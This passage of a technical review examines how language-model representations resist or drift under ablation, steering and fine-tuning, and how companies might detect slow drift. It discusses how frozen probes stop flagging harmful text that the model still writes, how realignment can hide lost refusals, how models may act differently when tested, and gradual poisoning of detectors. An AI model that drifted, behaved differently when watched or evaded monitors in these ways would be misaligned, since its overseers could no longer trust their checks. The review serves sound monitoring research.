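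Of the 81 directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit equally well. They chose directions associated with words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other directions.

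A straight line has no threshold, which matters for slow drift. In the first example, lowering λ from 1 to 0 in a thousand equal steps releases 0.003 per step and 3 in total, the same as removing the signal at once. The model would therefore compensate for small pushes in the same proportion as for large ones.

This holds only within limits, as the response levelled off once the signal had gone past full reversal. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), the nearest thing to a stepwise test, also suggests a limit. It removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backup response grew as more heads were removed. Part of that response came from other heads that normally lower the score of a copied token and now lowered it less. By the tenth removal, these heads were barely lowering the score at all, so they could compensate little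 further. However, each removal was abrupt, and the remaining weights did not change between removals.

The size of a push is also a poor predictor of how much a model will compensate for it. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared removing a block of an image model with random disturbances of the same size. Compensation depended on what the block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance. A model could therefore compensate more for a weak push along a direction that later components use than for a stronger push along one they do not use.

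### Restarts under steering

Some models also recover visibly in their replies. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, while steering them toward an unrelated topic at every token. They adjusted the strength of each steering direction, aiming for an average score of 30 out of 100 on the model's first attempt. Another model split each reply into attempts wherever the tested model explicitly started again, and scored each one.

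In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it toward the concept of body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75. The second still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

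McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance, "endogenous" because the recovery comes from the model itself. They count a recovery whenever the last attempt scores higher than the first, even if the last attempt is still poor. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Condition | Replies with a restart | Replies with a restart and a better score |
|---|---|---|
| Steered | 7.4% | 3.8% |
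| Steered, 26 selected features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steered, 26 random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Steered, with an instruction to return to the topic | 31.7% | 14.8% |

The models never restarted in a combined 7,892 trials without steering, so steering clearly caused the restarts. The other four models recovered in less than 1% of steered trials. All four were smaller, but they also differed in architecture or training, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

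A restart might suggest that the model had detected interference with its activations. To test this, the researchers took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of an off-topic reply and had the same model continue it without steering. The model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on, it restarted in only 2–3% of cases on the same questions, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. Reading its own off-topic text is therefore enough to make the model restart. The restart rate with steering may be somewhat low because the test used only questions with long off-topic replies, which excluded replies the model had corrected early.

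Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain, because the steering continues. In 447 successful recoveries, the text after the restart scored 54.5 on average. Steered text that followed an on-topic passage of the same length scored 30.4, and steered text with no such passage before it scored 8.7. On-topic context accounts for about half the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the correction may cause the rest of the improvement by providing better context or activating some internal mechanism. The comparison also favours the natural recoveries, which the researchers selected because the second attempt was better, so selection may explain some of the remaining half.

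The 26 sparse-autoencoder features responded differently to matched and mismatched pairs of questions and answers. Removing them reduced restarts by 25% and recoveries by 27%, while removing random features reduced neither. The 26 features clearly contribute to both behaviors, but they aren't a simple detector of off-topic text, because about half were no more active in off-topic text than in on-topic text. A check on 20 new questions adds little evidence. Removing all 26 features lowered recoveries from 5.0% to 3.8%, but with fewer than 240 trials in each condition, the difference is about three replies.

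Most of this fits the fourth outcome, a correction visible only in the output. The researchers kept adding the steering direction throughout, and the average activity of the 26 features was still 2.1 times its ordinary level after the correction. Later layers might also have cancelled part of the steering, but the study did not measure this.

Restarts were most common at intermediate strength. The researchers tried ten strengths, using the same one for every direction, and recoveries peaked at 1.0%, at a strength just below the level that usually derailed the first attempt. Weaker steering had little effect on the text, so there was nothing to correct, and stronger steering produced repetition or nonsense. There is reason to doubt that this kind of recovery would stop slow drift, because a concept could move some way before the model wrote anything that looked wrong. But the strength stayed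 constant within each reply, so the study didn't test what would happen if it rose gradually.

### The elasticity argument

Self-repair and restarts happen while the weights stay fixed. Further training, which changes the weights, could return a model to an earlier state. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models generally tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity. Alignment here means fine-tuning a model to behave as its developers intend, for example by answering safely.

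Their argument starts from the fact that training a model to predict text is the same as training it to compress text. A model that assigns probability p to a token can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it gains most by compressing the largest part of its data well.

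Ji and colleagues consider a large pretraining dataset D₁, a small alignment dataset D₂ and an even smaller new dataset D₃. They prove that as D₃ grows, compression of the alignment data worsens faster than compression of the pretraining data, by a factor of about

k = |D₁| / |D₂|

where the bars stand for the size of a dataset. With a million pretraining texts and a thousand alignment texts, k is 1,000. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the soft spring far more than the stiff one, and the larger dataset is the stiff spring.

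The proof makes the strong assumptions that tokens are only 0 or 1, that the model captures the data perfectly up to some length and not beyond, and that the data follow a particular skewed distribution. More importantly, it treats the model as fitted to all three datasets together, whereas developers normally train on them one after another. Once pretraining ends, the pretraining texts no longer contribute to the gradient, so whatever pulls the model back during fine-tuning has to come from the weights or the new data. The theorem may still describe real fine-tuning, but that needs separate evidence.

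### Testing for resistance and rebound

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and collected replies from each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later checkpoints' replies, and vice versa. Training later checkpoints on earlier replies gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. The difference was sometimes clear (0.1589 against 0.2018 for Llama 2 7B on general instructions) and sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 for the same model on a dataset about truthfulness).

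The loss on a set of replies depends both on how far the model is from the one that wrote them and on how predictable the replies are, so a lower loss does not necessarily mean that the model moved more easily. If later checkpoints write more varied replies, training on those replies will give a higher loss even without any resistance. All three checkpoints had already been through some fine-tuning, so none was the pretrained model.

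In the rebound test, models trained first on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, such as favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models given more positive examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. A higher starting point could explain the faster fall, but not the lower final score. The effect was stronger in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining.

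The negative examples pushed the models in a chosen direction, so it is hard to tell whether the models returned to their pretrained behaviour or just learned the new one quickly. Training on neutral text and then measuring the distance to the pretrained model would have been a cleaner test.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned aligned models on harmless instructions, using either the examples with the largest gradients or those with moderate ones. They then measured the fine-tuned models' KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) from the pretrained and aligned models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the divergence from the pretrained model was 0.14 after training on large-gradient examples and 0.18 after training on moderate ones. The divergence from the aligned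 model was 0.25 and 0.17, respectively.

Large-gradient examples left the model closer to its pretrained behaviour, as elasticity predicts. But their answers averaged only 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the moderate-gradient examples, so the change may be partly one of format. The evidence from the weights is also modest, because the gradients of the large-gradient examples pointed only slightly more toward the pretrained weights, and only in parts of the last layer.

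In one comparison that seems relevant to small steps, Qwen2.5 was fine-tuned on four ordinary tasks in a row and tested after each one. Harmful requests succeeded 36.7% of the time on average across the four stages. Capping the size of the gradient reduced this only to 31.2%, while training on moderate-gradient examples reduced it to 10.2%. But the cap may not have made the steps much smaller, because the optimizer was a version of Adam, whose steps depend little on the overall size of the gradient. The result therefore doesn't rule out that smaller steps help.

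### A rebound in both directions

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound without a special pull toward pretraining. They split the change in a model's behaviour during fine-tuning into a driving term, which depends on the new data, and a rebound term, which depends on the model's current output. In the simplest case, for the choice of a single token, the rebound term is

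rebound = −a·C₊ + (1 − a)·C₋

Here a is the probability of an aligned reply, C₊ measures how concentrated the aligned replies are on a few tokens, and C₋ does the same for the misaligned ones. Each C is a sum of squared probabilities, so it is 1 if all the replies use one token and 0.25 if they are spread evenly over four.

For a model that gives aligned replies 90% of the time, with C₋ = 0.5, the rebound term is −0.90 + 0.05 = −0.85 if those replies all use the same token, which is a strong push away from alignment. If the replies are spread over four tokens, the term is only about −0.18. For a model that gives aligned replies just 10% of the time, the term is positive whether the replies use one token or four, and it pushes toward alignment. A narrow set of training examples should therefore produce a less durable change, whether toward or away from alignment.

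In this account, reversion requires further training on text that differs from what the model already writes. It doesn't happen spontaneously, as the name "rebound" might suggest. If the new training text had exactly the same distribution as the model's own output, the driving term in the equations would cancel the rebound term and the model wouldn't change.

Huang and colleagues report reversals in both directions for safety, sentiment and emergent misalignment, which fits poorly with the idea that a model returns only to its pretrained state. Their theory assumes that the effect of training on one example on the model's response to others stays roughly constant, which is more plausible over a short run than a long one.

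They also found that a model relearns a behaviour faster than it first learned it, even after other training has weakened that behaviour. Earlier alignment evidently has a lasting effect that can't be seen in the model's current behaviour. Such results are worth checking for differences in answer length, which explained most of the rapid recovery in Rao and colleagues' cycles of misalignment and realignment.

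### Behaviour that returns while the edit stays

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, measured both behaviour and weights. They used two edits to build steering permanently into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit made the models refuse harmful requests far less often, and the other shortened their answers. They then fine-tuned each edited model on ordinary data, using either supervised examples or reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over the five models.

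| Measure | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Answer length (tokens) | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

To measure how much of an edit's effect survived, they used

share kept = (original − after training) / (original − after the edit)

For Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate fell from 0.96 to 0.01, then rose to 0.51 after supervised fine-tuning, so 0.45 of the original 0.95 drop remained, or 47%. The average across the five models was 31%, so supervised fine-tuning removed 69% of the effect. Reinforcement learning removed only 2%. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally removes less of the effect.

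Only about 0.1% of the supervised examples contained refusals, so the data opposed the edit only slightly. Fine-tuning on the same data hardly changed refusal rates in most of the unedited models, but SOLAR-10.7B was an exception. Its refusal rate fell from 0.60 to 0.04 after the edit and returned to 0.62 after fine-tuning. An unedited copy with the same fine-tuning reached 0.79, so the edit may still have had some effect even though the refusal rate had returned to about its original level.

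Averaged over all 20 runs, training restored only 0.4% of what the edit had removed from or added to the weights. The figure was about 1.0% even in the runs where refusal largely came back, and it stayed below 2% in every run. Training changed the weights about 2.9 times as much along the steering direction as along random directions, but very little of that change moved them back toward their original values.

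A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a hundred weights of 0.01 each multiply the same input of 1, and the output is the sum of the results, 1.00. An edit sets one weight to zero, so the output falls to 0.99. Gradient descent then raises all hundred weights by 0.0001, because each affects the output equally. The output is back at 1.00, but the edited weight has regained only 1% of what it lost. Training doesn't single out the edited weight for repair, so we would expect it to recover little when many other weights have the same effect on the output.

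This is compensation by the definition above, because the function returned while the edit was still in place. Unlike self-repair, it required further training. Glass and colleagues did not trace which parts of the model took over the function or test whether the original steering direction still controls the recovered behaviour, though they suspect it does not.

### From abrupt recovery to slow resistance

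Models recover from abrupt perturbations to some degree, and it is fair to describe a slow shift as a series of small perturbations. But this doesn't establish that models resist slow shifts, because there is almost no evidence that their recovery can keep pace with a continuing push.

Whether an imposed shift lasts depends on how the model compensates for it. Suppose the model offsets 70% of every push, the share that McGrath and colleagues measured in middle layers. A thousand pushes of 0.01 would add up to 10 without compensation and to 3 with it. Compensation of this kind slows the drift but doesn't stop it, so the concept would still reach 10 after about 3,300 pushes.

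If something removes 5% of the accumulated shift at every step, the same pushes move the concept only until the amount removed each step equals the push. This happens at a shift of 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, and the concept stays there however long the pushes continue. A single push of 10 would shrink to about 0.06 within a hundred steps. For a model like this, recovery from an abrupt push would be good evidence of resistance to slow ones.

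The single-run experiments support the first picture, at least for moderate pushes. In Ahmad and colleagues' linear fit, compensation depends on the total dose, and the fit does not imply that the dose shrinks over time. The reserve can also run out, as it nearly did in Pythia-410M.

The second picture requires a steady pull back, and the clearest source is training data that still uses the old concept. In the earlier one-weight example, the true texts provided this pull, so the weight settled at the share of false texts instead of drifting all the way to 1. Elasticity would provide a pull even without such texts, but existing tests don't establish that it does. Luo and colleagues found evidence against it when they deleted grammar forms from the training data. The representations of those forms eventually deteriorated, and only an added pull toward the old weights prevented this.

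In studies of self-repair, the components that compensate have fixed weights, but training can change those weights too. An update that makes "ball" more likely after a description of a hockey puck adjusts any weight that can contribute, including weights in components that would otherwise have offset the change. A model could therefore compensate well for an ablation but gradually lose that ability under directed training. *Layer of Truth* found that continued training on false text replaced well-established answers, so whatever resistance those models had was not enough when the share of false text was high.

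To test this directly, researchers could interrupt the false training at several points, continue training on neutral text that never mentions the concept, and measure whether the concept's representation moves back. For steering, they could raise the strength gradually during one long reply and compare the result with a reply steered at the final strength from the start. Restarts would be a poor measure on their own, because McKenzie and colleagues' method counts only explicit ones. Researchers would also need to check whether later layers had offset the steering.

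### Whether restored behaviour means a restored representation

A return to the old behaviour does not show that the old representation has returned. In Glass and colleagues' models, refusal came back although the edit remained almost intact. Huang and colleagues' models could appear to have lost their earlier training and still relearn it unusually fast. Even for self-repair, McGrath and colleagues measured the answer's score and left open whether later layers also replace the features the ablated layer would have supplied. If later layers restore only the score, the model could still fail at another task that needs those features.

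Sometimes the representation remains throughout, as it did for French early in the fine-tuning of Luo and colleagues' bilingual model. French output returned quickly because the model had little to rebuild. In another model, output might return just as quickly because the model has learned a new way to produce the same answers.

To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to test the recovered model on related tasks outside the recovery training. If the model answers "puck" again but still describes pucks as round in a story or a physics problem, the training has restored the answer but left the concept partly changed. A frozen probe can help, but if it fails, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have recovered the old meaning in a new encoding.

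## Detecting slow drift and holding a representation in place

The usual argument that slow drift escapes notice assumes that a company compares each version of its model only with the previous one, that each change is too small for its tests to detect, and that the changes add up instead of cancelling out. Under these assumptions, weekly updates could eventually produce a shift of any size without setting off an alarm.

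### How far small steps can lead

If each update rotates a concept direction by 8 degrees, the cosine similarity between neighbouring versions is cos 8° = 0.99, which looks like no change. After eleven updates that continue the same rotation, the direction has turned 88 degrees and its cosine similarity with the original is only 0.03.

Random rotations lead much less far. Let u₀ be the original direction and u_k the direction after k updates, all of length 1. An update by an angle θ gives

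u_(k+1) = cos θ · u_k + sin θ · v_k

where v_k is a random direction perpendicular to u_k. In a space with thousands of dimensions, v_k is also nearly perpendicular to u₀, so it hardly affects the cosine with the original. Each update therefore multiplies that cosine by about cos θ, and after n updates it is about (cos θ)ⁿ. Eleven random steps of 8 degrees leave 0.90, and it would take about 340 to bring the cosine down to 0.03.

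| Updates | Cosine with previous version | Cosine with original, same rotation | Cosine with original, random rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 11 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.90 |

Real updates can cancel out even more than random ones. If v_j is now the change in an activation during update j, the total squared distance after t updates is

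‖h_t − h₀‖² = Σ ‖v_j‖² + 2 Σ v_a·v_b

where the last sum covers every pair of updates. The dot products are positive when updates push the same way, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when they oppose each other. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, measured this in a 48-layer language model that learned seven tasks in a row. With LoRA, the squared distance came to 40–56% of the sum of the squared steps. Perpendicular steps would give 100%, and seven equal steps in the same direction would give 700%.

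Even so, the LoRA models moved further from the original with each new task. By the end, activations for general maths texts had changed by 64% of their original size in one LoRA setup and 97% in another. Nobody was training these models toward a chosen target, so updates might cancel each other less in directed drift. A ratio well above 100% would suggest that the updates share a direction, although ordinary training on one kind of text could also produce it. Wu did not use the ratio to warn of drift.

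### Why a fixed reference works, and why it raises false alarms

Suppose an alarm goes off whenever activations have moved by more than a distance τ. If the company compares each version with the previous one, the total shift after n updates without an alarm could be as much as nτ, which grows without limit as updates accumulate. If it compares every version with one saved original, the total shift is at most τ as long as no alarm goes off, however many updates there were. The company only needs to keep an old checkpoint, or the old activations for a fixed set of texts.

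Weekly measurements would also work if the company kept each change v_j, since the changes add up to the total shift. But similarity scores of 0.99 can't be added up this way, because each score leaves out the direction of the change.

The drawback is that τ limits the distance between activations, and a harmless change of encoding can move them far. Rotating the food vectors by 90 degrees moved each by 1.4 times its length, yet the model sorted the foods as before. In the table above, an alarm set at a cosine of 0.95 would go off at the third update if the rotations continued in the same direction, but also at the sixth if they were random.

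An alarm at the last layer can be more selective if the output matrix stays frozen. Wu shows that the gap between the scores of two tokens then changes by exactly

new gap = old gap + (u_y − u_c)·(h_t − h₀)

where u_y and u_c are the two tokens' rows in the output matrix. Suppose "puck" leads "ball" by 3 and the difference between their rows is (2, 0). A shift of (0, 5) in the activation leaves the lead at 3, while the much smaller shift (−1.5, 0) removes it. Measuring drift along such directions ignores movement that can't affect the answer, but it covers only the chosen texts and tokens.

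The choice of reference version and test texts also matters. In Wu's experiment, the model's forgetting of a task correlated closely with drift on that task's texts, measured from the checkpoint at which the model had just learned the task (rank correlation 0.85). Drift on general texts, measured from the pretrained model, did not explain the forgetting. A company that wants to protect a particular concept should therefore measure drift on texts that involve the concept, starting from a version in which someone has checked it.

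*Zero-Direction Probing* (Pandey, 2025) proposes a different fixed reference, the directions in which the original model's activations are always zero. Any activity in those directions after an update indicates a change. If an activation of (2, 1, 0) becomes (2, 1, 0.5), about 5% of its squared length is in the direction that was previously zero. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiments. The method would flag a harmless rotation into a zero direction but miss tomato's move from vegetable to fruit, which used only directions that were already active. With 1,000 texts and vectors of 2,304 numbers, at least 1,304 directions are zero just because there are too few texts, so the method could flag a new text even if the model hadn't been updated.

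Frozen probes can also miss a problem. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained to lower a probe's score for harmful text. When the probe was frozen, it soon stopped flagging harmful replies, even though the models still wrote them. The activations for harmful and harmless text had moved together past the probe's boundary, and a newly trained probe could still separate them. Probes refitted throughout training rotated by up to about 90 degrees. If training has pushed a model to lower a frozen probe's score, the absence of alarms from that probe is therefore weak evidence that the problem is gone.

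### Steps too small to measure

Behavioural tests have a detection threshold because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan (2026) measured this threshold for questions such as whether a model would take more resources or access than its task needs. He first compared two sets of answers from the same model, where the true difference is zero. Across 40 model setups, the measured difference was typically about 3 percentage points.

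The smallest shift that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is 2.8 standard errors. With 30 questions in six wordings each, that shift was about 3 points for a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many questions.

If a model loses one point per update, a test with a 3-point threshold will usually pass every version if it compares each one with the version before. If it compares them with the original instead, it has about an 80% chance of detecting the loss after three updates. Small steps therefore delay detection but don't prevent it, as long as the reference stays fixed.

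### Gradual poisoning of detectors

Security researchers have long known that repeated small updates can leave a system vulnerable. *BEBP* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes "chronic poisoning", which makes network intrusion detectors worse over several rounds of retraining. It compares this to an earlier attack named after the story of the frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating up.

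A fixed reference doesn't help if it tracks the wrong quantity. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021), Pang, Yang and colleagues kept an image classifier's accuracy within its normal range over many small updates, then reduced it from 82.09% to 27.66% with one more. Comparing the accuracy with its original level would have revealed little before that last update.

### The boiling-frog experiment

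In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) tested how fast a gradual change has to be before a detector notices it. The experiment used four simulated robots, each with a small network that predicts its next sensor readings. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a growing error to the velocity readings for 700 steps. Three kinds of detector compared the network's prediction errors with those from the normal period, so they all had a fixed reference.

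The detection rate rose from about 0% to about 100% within a narrow range of drift rates. This threshold varied by about a factor of ten between settings of the same kind of detector, but hardly changed with the size of the prediction network. Hong concludes that the system absorbs drift below the threshold as normal variation.

A simpler explanation is the length of the test. The added error was the drift rate multiplied by the number of steps, so after 700 steps a rate of 0.0003 had added an error of 0.21 and a rate of 0.004 had added 2.8. A slower drift would add the same error in a longer test, and a detector with a fixed reference might then catch it. The experiment therefore measured only how much drift was detectable within 700 steps.

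No detector caught an error that rose and fell in a regular cycle. Hong attributes this to the positive and negative errors cancelling out, but the cyclic errors were also much smaller. At a setting of 0.01, the steady error reached 7 while the cyclic one never exceeded 0.01. Size can't fully explain why the detectors missed the cyclic errors, because the strongest one peaked at 0.5, which is larger than the steady error that the most sensitive detectors caught. In any case, an error that keeps returning to zero isn't drift in the sense used here.

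A more serious problem is that damage can come before detection. At one drift rate, the one-legged robot fell over an average of 25 steps after the drift began, before any detector had gone off. However, it was unstable to begin with and fell about half the time with almost no drift.

Little of this carries over directly to language models. Hong corrupted the inputs to fixed networks, whereas training changes the language model itself, and he lists transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, as untested. The numerical thresholds depend on the robots and the detectors. The high false-alarm rate of one standard method does seem a relevant warning. The method adds up small deviations over time, and it gave false alarms in more than 95% of cases without drift. Hong attributes this to the method assuming steady background noise, whereas the pattern of the network's prediction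 errors changes over time even without drift.

### Probes anchored to examples

A probe is less dependent on a model's coordinates if it reads how a text relates to known examples. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, choose several hundred texts as anchors and replace each activation with a list of its angles to them:

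r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(a_k))]

They then train an ordinary probe on these lists. Each text gets one number per anchor regardless of the model's size, so the same probe can run on a different model.

In the food example, apple and carrot can serve as anchors.

| Food | Angle to apple | Angle to carrot |
|---|---|---|
| Pear | 53° | 180° |
| Tomato | 180° | 53° |
| Tomato after all foods rotate by 90° | 180° | 53° |
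| Tomato after it alone moves to (2, 0) | 27° | 153° |

The angles are suited to detecting drift because they stay the same under a harmless rotation but change when tomato moves. But this works only if the updated model processes the anchors again. With the old anchor activations, the rotation would change tomato's angles to 90° and 143°.

Bakker and Louizos tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using probes that distinguished unsafe prompts from harmless ones that look similar. They froze the probes, then quantized the models or fine-tuned them on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The table shows the change in AUC in hundredths, with the range across settings.

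| Model and update | Standard probes | Anchored, six layers, old anchors | Anchored, six layers, reprocessed anchors | Anchored, one layer, old anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, quantized | −3.6 to −2.3 | −0.3 | – | −2.6 to −2.3 |
| 7B, quantized | −0.3 to −0.2 | −0.1 to +0.1 | – | −0.4 to −0.2 |
| 3B, fine-tuned | −9.8 to −8.0 | −4.2 to −3.3 | −6.5 to −3.2 | −7.4 to −4.0 |
| 7B, fine-tuned | −8.1 to −4.8 | −1.2 to −0.1 | −1.5 to −0.2 | −13.0 to −6.5 |

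Anchored probes that combined six layers held up much better than standard ones. But their advantage doesn't seem to come from cancelling rotations, because reprocessing the anchors did not reliably improve the results and sometimes made them worse. In the fine-tuned 7B model, anchoring a single layer made the results worse overall.

The improvement may come from combining the layers. The standard probes each used one layer, and the researchers averaged their results, so the comparison changes both the anchors and the number of layers. A standard probe on all six layers would show how much the anchors contribute. The researchers also tested only one monitor and a single short update at a time, so the results don't show how well anchored probes would work over a long series of updates.

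A probe can fail without any obvious sign when it is moved to a different model. Anchored probes trained on other models to predict whether a maths solution would turn out correct had an AUC of only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, close to chance. A new anchored probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B reached 0.79, so the information was present in that model.

### Realigning a monitor to the new model

The alternative is to keep the probe frozen and map the new activations into the space it was trained on. Duan did this with a map that needed no labels. Duan had also prepared more involved repairs, from recalibrating the scores to retraining the probe on labelled data, but did not need them.

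The same correction can also hide a real change. Suppose one number in a model's activations is 2 for harmful requests and −2 for harmless ones. Fine-tuning shrinks these values to 0.2 and −0.2, and the later layers don't adjust, so they barely respond to the difference and the model stops refusing harmful requests. A realignment map multiplies the number by ten, so the monitor gives the same readings as before fine-tuning.

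Whether this is a mistake depends on the monitor's purpose. If the company wants to screen users' requests, the monitor is right, because the requests are still harmful. But the company can't use the realigned monitor to tell whether the model still uses its concept of harm in the same way. Without realignment, though, the company would get false alarms after many harmless updates.

Repeated realignment can miss slow drift, just as step-by-step comparison can. Suppose tomato moves from −2 to 2 over eight updates, 0.5 at a time, while thousands of other foods stay in place. The company realigns each version to the previous one and investigates any food that is more than 1 out of place after realignment. Tomato is never more than 0.5 out of place, so the model comes to represent it as a fruit without the company investigating. If the company realigns each version to the original instead, tomato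 is 1.5 out of place by the third update, and the company investigates.

Leaving texts about the monitored concept out of the fitting makes it harder for the map to absorb a change in that concept. But if the remaining texts hardly vary in the directions the monitor uses, the map will be least accurate in those directions. The company could fit one map with the texts about the concept and one without them, and investigate where the two disagree.

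### Fixed labelled cases as a check

A fixed set of labelled cases would help to show whether realigning a monitor has repaired it or hidden drift in the model's concept. People would label the cases once, and the company would keep them out of training and realignment. After each update, the company would run the realigned monitor on the cases, have the model apply the concept to them, and compare both results with those of the original version.

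If only the encoding changes, both results should stay the same. In the example with harmful requests, the monitor's readings would stay the same but the model would stop refusing, which would reveal the change that realignment had hidden. If tomato were one of the cases, its move would probably change both results.

The check can only find changes in the cases it includes. If drift regroups 1% of a concept's cases, a random sample of 30 has a 26% chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 cases, and distinguishing a real change from noise takes more. The set should include extra borderline cases, since they are likely to cross a boundary first.

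Kaplan's results show another gap. He fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful, and tested each copy with step-by-step reasoning on and off. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of desired answers to the questions about resources and access, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
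|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model seemed unaffected until at least three-quarters of the advice it was trained on was harmful. But measurements of its activations changed steadily as the harmful share rose, in line with its answers when reasoning was off. A fixed set of questions, asked only with reasoning on, would have missed a large shift. Kaplan trained each copy separately from the same original, so the experiment didn't show slow drift in a single model, but such drift could stay hidden in the same way.

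Models may also behave differently when a question looks like a test. Kaplan found no sign that this had affected his results, but he could not rule it out. And if developers choose between versions of a model by their scores on the fixed cases, the model's handling of those cases may stay the same while its handling of similar ones drifts.

The labels can also cause problems because they preserve the original concept along with its mistakes, so a deliberate improvement counts as drift. Someone then has to decide whether to change a label, and if they change a few every month, the reference starts to drift too. The company should keep the first set of labels and report results against both the original and the current ones.

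### Limiting the drift itself

Developers can also try to prevent drift. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, a strong enough pull toward the pretrained weights preserved the representations of unused grammar forms. Activation capping can limit movement along one direction during a conversation. A third option is to restrict where new training can change the model.

Wu tested this in a model with a built-in memory table, in which short sequences of tokens determine the rows the model looks up. Training changed only the rows that the new task used and left the rest of the model frozen. Text that uses none of the changed rows produces exactly the same activations as before. Activations for general maths texts shifted by 25% after the first task, and the shift stayed at about that size through all seven tasks. The model's general performance on maths and code hardly changed. Developers can also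 inspect the changed rows and restore the old ones.

But the model learned difficult tasks less well this way. Later tasks also changed rows that earlier tasks had used, so the model forgot the earlier tasks about as much as the model with a single, continually trained LoRA adapter. The same overlap limits the protection against directed drift. False text about hockey pucks would change many of the rows used for true text about pucks, so the table would protect most other concepts but not the concept of a puck.
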